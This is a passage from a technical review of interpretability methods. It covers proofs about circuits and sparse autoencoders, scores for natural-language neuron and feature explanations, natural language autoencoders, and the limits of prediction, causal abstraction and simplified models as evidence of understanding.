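| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.31 s and 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.11 s and 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 s and 180 s |

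More than half of the sampled circuits failed on images almost identical to the ones Hadad and colleagues had used to select them. All the proved circuits passed, by construction, and needed only a few more components. But the proofs cover only such near-identical images, so they usually don't cover a new photograph of a cat.

Ladner and Althoff applied the same idea to GPT-2. For a given sentence, they built a region around the activations that its paraphrases produce at each layer. A verifier then found an upper limit on the sparse autoencoder or transcoder's worst error in that region, and a search for inputs with large errors found a lower limit. At layer 1, the autoencoder's error was typically below 1 in every coordinate, but paraphrasing can change the model's own activations by about as much. Both limits were higher at later layers, so overestimation by the verifier can't explain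 the increase.

They then retrained the layer 6 autoencoder to keep its worst error in such regions small. This cut the provable limit by about 90%, and the autoencoder used 81% fewer active features. Still, they could prove only that two or three of the 20 most active features would stay among the top 20 under paraphrasing, perhaps because GPT-2 is itself sensitive to wording.

These proofs cover one layer at a time. Extending them to the whole model would require showing that inputs in one layer's region always produce outputs inside the next layer's region. At layer 6, the regions were about five times too small for that.

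### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A verifier usually treats a network as a list of weights, without using what people have learned about how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether such an explanation could make a proof shorter. They wanted to prove lower bounds on a network's average accuracy over all its inputs, and a bound proved this way is certain.

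Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to run them all for comparison.

According to the explanation, the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. For the input (5, 9, 10, 3), the 10 gets about 77% of the attention and the 9 gets most of the rest. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues worked this out from one transformer and then confirmed that the same measurements held for all 151.

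Each of their proofs combines a general theorem with a calculation. The theorem shows that the calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design, so running it on a particular network's weights gives a lower bound on that network's accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Where a proof doesn't use the exact behaviour of some part of the network, it has to assume the worst case for that part.

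The longest proof runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy without explaining how the network works. A much shorter one relies on the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If several different numbers take attention away from the largest, replacing them all with copies of the most harmful one can only make the network's answer worse, so the proof only has to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of possible values, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

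A proof that uses less than cubic computation can't check every combination of three numbers. The shorter proofs use the rest of the explanation. Because attention depends mainly on a number's size, they can group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for the group.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
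| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff" trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude bound on one part's errors | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Cutting the operations by another factor of sixteen lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points.

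The "mean+diff" trick shows how a small insight can tighten a bound. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, y and z − y, where y ranges from 0 to 10 and z from 0 to 1. The lowest possible total is 0. Minimizing each part separately gives 0 + (−10) = −10, because it sets y to 0 in the first part and 10 in the second. Moving the −y into the first part before minimizing gives the correct minimum of 0. To see that this is worth doing, one has to know which part depends strongly on which variable.

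Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs tended to use more of the explanation. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds were tighter for transformers that the explanation described more closely. In the group with the clearest trend, a measure of how well the attention pattern fits the explanation accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness.

These results suggest grading explanations by the proofs they lead to. A better explanation would give a shorter proof, a tighter bound or both. *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 paper on explanatory virtues, presents compact proofs as a test of accuracy and simplicity together. The grade is imperfect because a good explanation can still give a loose bound if the proof based on it is clumsy.

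The cubic proof also works for longer inputs. For transformers that find the largest of 20 numbers, it established an average lower bound of 88.4% on accuracy in under two minutes. Running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 did. Gross and colleagues estimated the true accuracy at 99.5% from samples. Sampling is therefore enough for someone who only wants to know the accuracy, but the proof also provides certainty and tests the explanation.

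### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle was noise that the explanation doesn't cover. In these transformers, one simple pattern accounts for nearly all of the attention scores and is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. Replacing the full table of scores with this pattern causes little error.

But the table is the product of several matrices, and a short proof has to avoid multiplying them out. Gross and colleagues therefore tried simplifying each matrix separately, which introduced a small error each time. In practice these errors have little effect when combined, but a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination unless it includes an argument that rules it out. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude too large, which made the accuracy bound worthless.

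They suspect that often no short argument exists, because the errors cancel for no particular reason. If so, a proof about a deep network would face this problem at every layer, and the worst case would grow the way approximation errors do in a long chain. One response is to give up proof. ARC, which supported the compact-proofs work, does this with its mechanistic estimates.

Later work has extended compact proofs to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of four or five objects into one. It converts its own explanation and an earlier one into accuracy bounds to decide between them.

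People have written all these proofs by hand, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main barrier to proving claims about larger models. The paper proposes generating proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A general procedure for doing this could work for any model with a trained crosscoder. For at least one of its examples, though, the paper leaves the formal proof to future work.

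## How well do written explanations of neurons predict their activations?

Most explanations of neurons are sentences such as "fires on words about understanding", which no solver can check. To test one, a person or a language model reads it and predicts what the neuron does on a given text. Suppose the text is "She finally grasped the idea", and the reader rates the five words 0, 1, 9, 0 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the neuron's real activations are 0, 0, 3.1, 0 and 0, the rating for "grasped" is about three times too high, but the ratings have a correlation of 0.98 with the activations. In an easier test, the reader would predict only whether the neuron fires anywhere in the text.

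The predictor here is the written explanation together with its reader. Readers may disagree about whether "know" is a word about understanding, for example, so a low score can result from the explanation, the reader or both.

### OpenAI's simulation scores

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both the writing and the testing of explanations for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They showed GPT-4 the text excerpts that activated a neuron most strongly and asked it for a short explanation. GPT-4 then simulated the neuron by predicting its activation on each token of new text, using only the explanation and the text. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

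An explanation's score depends heavily on the test text. Neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample may contain no activations. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a review of this work, explains that the OpenAI team therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, computed on a mix of random excerpts and those that activate the neuron most strongly.

The team explained all 307,200 neurons in the model. According to OpenAI's summary, over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Neurons in layer 10 had an average top-and-random score of 0.147. A correlation of that size accounts for about 2% of the variance, even after the best possible rescaling. The team then searched layer 10 for weighted combinations of neurons that were easier to explain. These averaged 0.718, which accounts for about half of the variance. Scores were lower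 in later layers and in larger models.

Bills and colleagues also defined an ablation score, which tests whether the simulated activations can replace the real ones:

ablation score = 1 − (change in the model's predictions with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron's mean activation).

A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that is no better than always guessing the mean scores 0. This score takes much more computation than correlation, so the researchers mostly used correlation as a proxy.

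### Does the neuron fire on all and only the inputs described?

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the best of these explanations by a stricter standard. It treated an explanation as the claim that a neuron has a positive activation on every input that fits the description and on no others, which is threshold prediction with τ = 0.

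They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. To test whether a neuron fires on everything its explanation describes, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence containing each. They checked these sentences by hand and found that over 95% were valid. To test whether the neuron fires on anything else, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated it and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the passages fit the explanation.

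The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall was 0.50. In other words, the neurons stayed silent on about a third of the inputs that fit their descriptions, and half of the inputs that activated them didn't fit. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, was 0.56. These are some of the errors:

| Explanation | Fired as predicted | Failed to fire | Fired unexpectedly in a sentence about |
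|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | Wednesday | Thursday | Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence |
| Four-digit years | 1959 | 2003 | Updating a website |
| Color-related words | Violet and pink | Magenta | Opening a bakery |

An explanation can have a near-perfect simulation score and still make such errors. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the described inputs don't activate it, so the precision is 0.5. The simulation score used ten excerpts, of which five were the neuron's strongest and five were random. The strongest excerpts all contain "2000", so only a random excerpt containing "2001" could reveal the mistake. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of drawing one is about 0.5%. Among the 300 neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with the F1 score, so it was no help in picking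 out the better explanations. (All 300 had high simulation scores, which leaves little room for a correlation.)

Some of the errors come from the vagueness of English. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or just pizza ingredients, and suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language.

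Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's behavior as their explanations suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If some neurons represent the year, giving them the values they have when the year is 2000 should change the answer to 2001. They ran several such tasks on groups of neurons selected by their explanations. Except for neurons explained as responding to numbers, these groups had about as much effect as randomly chosen neurons. Neurons selected because their activations tracked the relevant words had much more effect. No single neuron changed the model's answers as predicted on any task, so part of the problem may be that one neuron is too small a unit to explain.

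### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest activations?

The OpenAI team based its explanations on the strongest activations, which was a long-standing practice. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, trace it to a 2009 paper by Dumitru Erhan, who proposed understanding a neuron by finding the input that activates it most. Ignoring weaker activations would lose little if they had little effect on the network.

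Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set one neuron at a time to zero in ResNet-50, an image classifier, and recorded how much this changed the classifier's accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 images. They then ranked the images by how strongly each activated the neuron and added up the changes, starting with the image that activated it most.

| Images included | Share of the neuron's total effect |
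|---|---|
| Strongest 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| Strongest 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| Strongest 2% | 10% |
| Strongest 10% | 31% |
| Strongest half | 77% |

The top 0.2% of images by activation account for 1.5% of the effect, so each matters more than an average image. But a method that uses only these images misses more than 98% of the effect. The exact shares depend on how neurons are removed, which here means setting them to zero. If a neuron has a similar moderate activation on every image, zeroing it affects them all, even though its activation carries little information about any of them. Replacing the activation with its mean might have attributed a larger share of the effect to the top images.

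A neuron's weaker activations can also have a different meaning from its strongest ones. One ResNet-50 neuron responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Methods based on the images that activate it most strongly found only the snow.

Oikarinen and Weng therefore explain a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. The explanation of the snow neuron begins

2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled + …,

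where each word stands for the probability that the concept is present in the image. They fit the weights to images across the whole range of activations and allow at most ten concepts. This makes the explanation a formula, although it still needs a reader to estimate the probabilities. They used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, and tested the predictions on 10,000 images that they had not used for fitting. The table compares the results with those of three earlier methods, including the two whose stability Yan and colleagues tested. The third, MILAN, is a network trained to describe a neuron's strongest images.

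| Method | Correlation | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| NetDissect | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Linear explanation, concepts from image labels | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| Linear explanation, concepts from SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.073 |

The best method's correlation of 0.38 is twice that of the best earlier method, but it still accounts for only about 14% of the variance. Its ablation score means that replacing the neuron's activations with the simulated ones causes about 7% less disturbance than replacing them with their mean. Bills and colleagues had also found ablation scores close to zero for most language-model neurons on random text.

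### Detection and fuzzing

Since 2023 much of this work has moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders, which tend to be easier to describe. A feature is inactive on nearly all text, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that predicting whether it is active matters more than predicting how active it is. They use two main tests, both of which are threshold predictions:

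- **Detection.** A language model reads the explanation and five short texts, and says which texts activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing.** Some words in each text are marked, and the model says whether the marked words are ones that activate the feature.

They scored each feature's explanation on 100 texts that activate the feature and 100 that don't, so random guessing would be right half the time. The activating texts included ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones. The median accuracy was 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, compared with 0.51 for explanations assigned to features at random. Explanations of neurons scored significantly lower than explanations of features.

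This design also shows that an explainer can miss part of a pattern when it sees only the strongest examples. For one feature, the strongest examples led to an explanation about buffers that separate or protect things. Examples from the whole activation range led to a broader explanation that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. But a wide sample can also hide the pattern. For another feature, the strongest examples led to a clear explanation about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while a wider sample led to a vague one about prepositions that scored 0.54.

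The same explanation can score very differently on different tests. One feature's explanation, about web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 for fuzzing but only 0.19 for simulation. A reader can easily tell a marked web address from other marked text, but has trouble predicting which parts of the address activate the feature. Another explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 for fuzzing and 0.43 for detection. The reader recognized the right words when they were marked, but couldn't tell which texts the feature responds to because such verbs are so common.

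The score also depends on which model uses the explanation to predict activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores than Llama 3.1 70B for the same explanations. Changing the model that wrote the explanations made less difference. Claude's explanations scored only slightly higher than Llama's, and both were about as good as a human's. Models have improved greatly since then, but this result suggests that a stronger explainer alone may not raise scores much. Some features may have no short description in terms of their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, but no simple description fits the texts that activate it.

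Scores changed little over the following year. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing on features from a much smaller model. Simulation scores for features are far higher than OpenAI's were for neurons. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports average correlations between 0.57 and 0.74 for groups of features in an autoencoder designed to order them from most to least important. The number of published explanations has kept growing. In November 2026, Neuronpedia, a website for browsing them, announced data on 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations contributed by its community.

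### Two sanity checks for scores

Oikarinen and colleagues show that nearly all of these tests compute a score s(a, c), where a lists a neuron's activations on a set of inputs and c lists how well the description fits each input. The tests differ in the function s, who or what supplies c, which inputs they use, and whether they score whole inputs or smaller pieces such as tokens. In one common test, people look at the images that activate a neuron most strongly and say whether the description fits. This measures only recall, because c doesn't affect the score for inputs where a is low.

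The two sanity checks from Oikarinen and colleagues make a correct description worse. The Missing Labels Test removes a random half of the inputs the description covers, and the Extra Labels Test adds random inputs until it covers about twice as many. A reliable score should fall in both tests. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues used real neurons from vision and language models, as well as ideal neurons that match a concept perfectly.

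Calculating the scores for an ideal neuron that fires on one input in a thousand shows why many of them fail. A correct description scores 1 on every measure in the table.

| Score | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels | Result of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 | Fails with extra labels |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | Fails with missing labels |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 | Fails both |
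| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.9995 | Fails with extra labels |
| AUROC, predicting the neuron from the description | 0.75 | 0.9995 | Fails with extra labels |
| AUROC, predicting the description from the neuron | 0.9997 | 0.75 | Fails with missing labels |
| Correlation, 25 active and 25 random inputs | About 0.58 | Usually 1 | Fails with extra labels |
| Correlation, random inputs | 0.71 | 0.71 | Passes |
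| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Passes |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 | Passes |

Recall and precision fail because each ignores one kind of error by definition. The other failures occur because the neuron rarely fires. Balanced accuracy, for instance, averages the accuracy on active inputs with the accuracy on inactive ones. Doubling the number of inputs the description marks as active mislabels only one in every 999 inactive inputs, which barely changes the average. For neurons that fire on more than a tenth of inputs, every score except recall passes the Extra Labels Test.

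Top-and-random correlation fails for the same reason that OpenAI's scores missed errors like the one about "2001". In this example, the 25 random inputs have only about a 2.5% chance of including any of the wrongly added ones. On real neurons, doubling the description lowered the top-and-random correlation in only 60% of cases, compared with more than 99.9% when the correlation was computed on purely random inputs.

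Five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, F1, IoU, AUPRC (the area under a curve of precision against recall) and cosine similarity (correlation without first subtracting the averages). Oikarinen and colleagues then tested the scores on neurons with known functions, such as those in a classifier's final layer, to see how reliably each ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, correlation on random inputs did best with 0.88, while top-and-random correlation got 0.66 and recall got 0.67.

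These results also weaken the case for detection scores. Detection measures balanced accuracy when it uses equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts. It can therefore hardly distinguish a correct explanation of a rare feature from one that is twice as broad. EleutherAI, which developed detection and fuzzing, acknowledged in a blog post that its tests favor recall and that random counterexamples are "a weak signal for precision". Texts that activate similar features would be harder counterexamples.

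Passing both checks is only a minimum requirement, since correlation passes even though it ignores scale.

### Natural language autoencoders

Another method uses much longer explanations and predicts much more. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models at Anthropic. The first model, the verbalizer, receives the full list of activations at one layer and one token and writes a few paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and predicts the activations from them. Training rewards the pair for low squared error, so the criterion is approximate prediction on average.

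After training, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance, so their RMS error was between 45% and 63% of the activations' standard deviation. These figures don't measure how well the reconstructions match the overall size of the activations, because the team first scaled every list to the same length.

We can't compare these results directly with simulation scores. A neuron explanation is one sentence that has to work for every input, and its reader never sees the activation. The verbalizer instead writes a new description for each activation after receiving it. To predict activations on a new text this way, someone would first have to run the model on that text, which already produces those activations. The verbalizer's score therefore measures how much information about an activation its English description preserves.

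The two models might also achieve high accuracy by using a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

But the descriptions contained many false claims about the text the model had read, and their rate stayed about the same throughout training while the reconstructions improved. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred at several nearby tokens. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim on a related subject hurt more than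 deleting an irrelevant one, so a claim can improve the prediction without being true.

Some of the accuracy also comes from the reconstructor's training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstructor reads each description inside a fixed prompt, so its resulting internal state isn't the activation we want. A learned conversion has to turn that state into the activation.

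Even so, the descriptions contain usable information. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the language model Qwen3-8B could identify facts about a text, such as the native language of the author of an essay written in English. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text itself. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that these autoencoders also work on lightly retrained versions of their original model, and were noticeably less accurate only for the largest model tested.

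### How strong a claim does a good score support?

A researcher can use a feature's explanation to learn what a text is about when the feature is active. Recall measures how often the explanation fits the texts that activate the feature. The 2025 study of language-specific features reports an average recall of 0.64. Recall doesn't depend on how rare the feature is.

Predicting activations from the explanation is much harder. The same study reports an average precision of 0.85. If half of its test texts activated the feature, as in Paulo and colleagues' design, the reported averages imply that the explanation wrongly predicts an activation on about 11% of inactive texts. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active on less than 0.1% of their data. If a thousand out of a million texts activated the feature, the explanation would correctly pick out 640 of them and wrongly pick out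 about 113,000 others. Only 0.6% of the predicted activations would be real. That is nearly six times better than choosing texts at random and may be enough to narrow a search, but it is a poor way to predict whether a text's activation exceeds the threshold. This calculation uses averages, and the best explanations do much better.

The low precision means that many texts that fit an explanation don't activate the feature. If a feature explained as "requests for dangerous chemicals" is inactive on a conversation, an auditor can't conclude that the conversation contains no such request.

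A top-and-random score of 0.8 supports the narrower claim that the explanation distinguishes a neuron's strongest excerpts from ordinary text. A correlation of 0.8 on a large random sample would be much better evidence that the explanation predicts the neuron's activations. With suitable rescaling, its predictions would account for 64% of the variance in those activations, leaving an RMS error of 60% of their standard deviation. Both scores apply only to text like the test text. OpenAI warned in 2023 that even its high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar text, because they describe a correlation, not the mechanism behind it.

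## Is accurate prediction enough for understanding?

Let g be a copy of the neuron in the running example, with the same weights and bias. This predictor is exact on every input, but nobody learns what the neuron does from it. A table that lists the neuron's output for every possible input is no better. Prediction is therefore evidence of understanding only if we restrict which predictors count.

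### Limits on size and running time

One restriction limits the explanation's description length, the number of bits needed to write it down. For a component with 20 on/off inputs and an on/off output, a table of outputs takes 2^20 (1,048,576) bits, one for each combination of inputs. If the rule "on when at least 15 inputs are on" predicts every output, a short program for that rule might take 300 bits.

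If the rule sometimes fails, we can add a list of the exceptions and count the bits in both the rule and the list. In the table, we assume that the exceptions follow no pattern.

| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of all outputs | 1,048,576 | 0 | 1,048,576 |
| Rule that is right on 90% of inputs | 300 | 491,800 | 492,100 |
| Rule that is right on 99% of inputs | 300 | 84,700 | 85,000 |
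| Rule that is always right | 300 | 0 | 300 |

Exact prediction requires the list of exceptions, even when it is hundreds of times longer than the rule. An approximate claim can leave the list out and report an error rate. (ARC's surprise accounting similarly adds the cost of an explanation to the cost of what it leaves unexplained.)

The length of an explanation depends on what its reader already knows, so *Evaluating Explanations* defines description length relative to a background theory. "Responds to dogs" is a short explanation for someone who can recognise dogs, but a program that recognises them could be as large as the network. Researchers use a cruder measure of simplicity when they count the entities in an explanation, such as a sparse autoencoder's active features. The paper reports that minimising description length instead helped avoid splitting features unnecessarily and gave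 a principled way to choose the dictionary size.

A limit on length isn't enough. The neuron in the running example has only three parameters, so a copy of it is about as short as the adder explanation. Other short explanations are very slow to use. A reader who has the training data can predict every neuron in a network by training the same architecture on that data with the same random seed, which takes only a few pages of code. Requiring a prediction to take less time than running the component rules out both the copy and the retraining. But looking up an answer in a table can be fast, so we also need the limit on length.

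An explanation can meet both limits and still be hard to understand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that a zip file is shorter than the original file but not obviously easier to understand.

Someone could make exact, approximate or threshold predictions by copying the network, without understanding it. A copy doesn't directly give the network's average output, so they would still have to run it many times or deduce the average from its weights. The equivalent shortcut for average prediction is to write down the average itself, which ARC tries to prevent by asking for averages in randomly chosen contexts.

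### Can a capable network have a short explanation?

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that a short explanation of a capable network exists. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't be beaten. Nobody knows a similarly short set of rules for Go, and they suggest that however many rules of good play we write down, the ones we leave out will still matter. They expect a network that plays Go well to reflect this complexity.

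A network that handles everyday knowledge has to contain even more. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, which we couldn't work out from any general principle. Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that researchers couldn't readily shrink networks for ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, below about 100,000 parameters, and that even the smaller networks were not readable. They concluded that we understand the code that trains a network far better than the trained network itself, and that research should concentrate on how networks learn.

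Lillicrap and Kording's argument is strong against a short, exact explanation of a whole network, because leaving out any fact about balloons would make some predictions wrong. It is much weaker against an approximate explanation of a single component, because a network can contain millions of arbitrary facts and still have one part that just adds two numbers. They accept that some tasks, such as steadying the eyes when the head moves, have simple solutions.

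They also consider whether a few summary quantities could describe a brain or a network, much as temperature and pressure describe a gas without tracking every atom. They reply that a gas's atoms are interchangeable, whereas each neuron may be unique. Results on average prediction so far are consistent with this. ARC's estimates work well in wide random networks, where the neurons in a layer are statistically alike, but ARC has not yet extended them to fully trained networks.

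### Several mechanisms can have the same outputs

The logical operation XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. We can compute it as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". These procedures use different intermediate results but always give the same answer. Correct predictions of the output therefore can't show which procedure a network uses. This objection applies to all four criteria, including exact prediction, because they concern only the output.

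In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations fit networks small enough to search thoroughly. In one example, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. They tried every way of removing neurons and connections, and found 85 smaller circuits that still gave the right answer on all their test data. They then looked for ways to interpret each remaining neuron as a logic gate consistent with its inputs and activations. On average, each circuit had 536 interpretations, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

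Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one explanation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond four did not clearly reduce it further. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

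These counts overstate the disagreement because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. Both could be correct, since a network with spare neurons might compute the same thing twice. Still, some of the explanations use different logic. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation, so limiting an explanation's size doesn't solve the problem.

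### Predicting the effects of interventions

A stricter test is whether an explanation lets us predict what happens when someone changes a value inside the network. This test suits work on circuits, which Barez and colleagues describe as a way to make explicit how components causally interact.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and two researchers disagree about one of its neurons. One says the neuron computes x + y and a later layer adds z. The other says it computes y + z and a later layer adds x. Both correctly predict the network's output on every input.

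To decide between them, we run the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 9). We then repeat the first run, but replace the neuron's activation with the one from the second run. If the neuron computes x + y, its new value is 9, and adding z = 3 gives an output of 12. If it computes y + z, its new value is 14, and adding x = 1 gives an output of 15. The network's actual output shows which prediction is right.

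Causal abstraction makes this idea precise. It treats the explanation as an algorithm with intermediate variables and maps each variable to the parts of the network that represent it. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. Researchers usually test this by swapping values between runs, as in the example. The interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

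Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests an explanation by making changes that should make no difference if the explanation is correct. If the neuron computes x + y, we can replace its activation on (1, 2, 3) with its activation on (0, 3, 7), and the output should still be 6 because x + y is 3 in both cases. If the neuron computes y + z instead, its value becomes 10 and the output becomes 11. In practice, researchers make many random replacements of this kind and measure how much of the network's performance remains.

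Passing either test is better evidence about the mechanism than predicting outputs alone, but it doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues also swapped values in their XOR network. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

An intervention can also put the network into a state it never reaches on its own. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over whether interventions can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the network normally works. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations still let people predict and control the network. Control may not require a unique explanation, but understanding what the network normally does still requires checking whether the pathway is active on ordinary inputs.

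### A flexible enough mapping fits any algorithm

The example used a simple mapping, in which one neuron stood for one variable. A real network may spread a variable across many neurons, so researchers often look for it in a weighted combination of them, which is a linear mapping. The definition of causal abstraction also allows far more complicated mappings.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on the mapping, almost any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. Their theorem has five assumptions:

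- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as with text.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the mapping can identify the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and then set the activations so that the rest of the network produces the right output. This is the copying problem again, but with the lookup table in the mapping instead of the predictor.

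Training can find such mappings in practice. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. For example, the correct completion of "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" is "Juana". Their proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names, then chooses the answer. With a complicated mapping, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

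A smaller network had to compare two pairs of inputs and decide whether both pairs matched or neither did. With linear mappings, the two algorithms based on comparing pairs fit much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones. With complicated mappings, they fit almost perfectly at every layer. The difference between layers, which had seemed to show where the network stored each comparison, therefore depended on the type of mapping. A third algorithm, which first copies one input, scored about 50% with every mapping. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their most complicated mapping was too small to fit this algorithm.

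The best reply is to restrict the mapping and test it on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low. The accuracy of linear mappings also followed the 410-million-parameter model's own performance during training more closely than the accuracy of nonlinear mappings did. This suggests that linear mappings are more informative, though Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that conclusion formally. A limit on description length should also cover the mapping. Otherwise, an explanation can be short only because its complexity has been moved into the mapping.

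### Simplified models can fail on new inputs

An explanation can also pass every test on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied this by simplifying small transformers and comparing the simplified versions with the originals.

Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models had to choose the right closing bracket when the opening one was at least ten positions earlier. To do this, an attention head in the second layer compares a list of numbers for the current position with a list for each earlier position, and attends most to the best match. Friedman and colleagues simplified these lists by keeping only the few directions in which they varied most.

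With just four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. When brackets were nested more deeply than in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplified model with eight directions did worse than the original at depths of 11 and 12.

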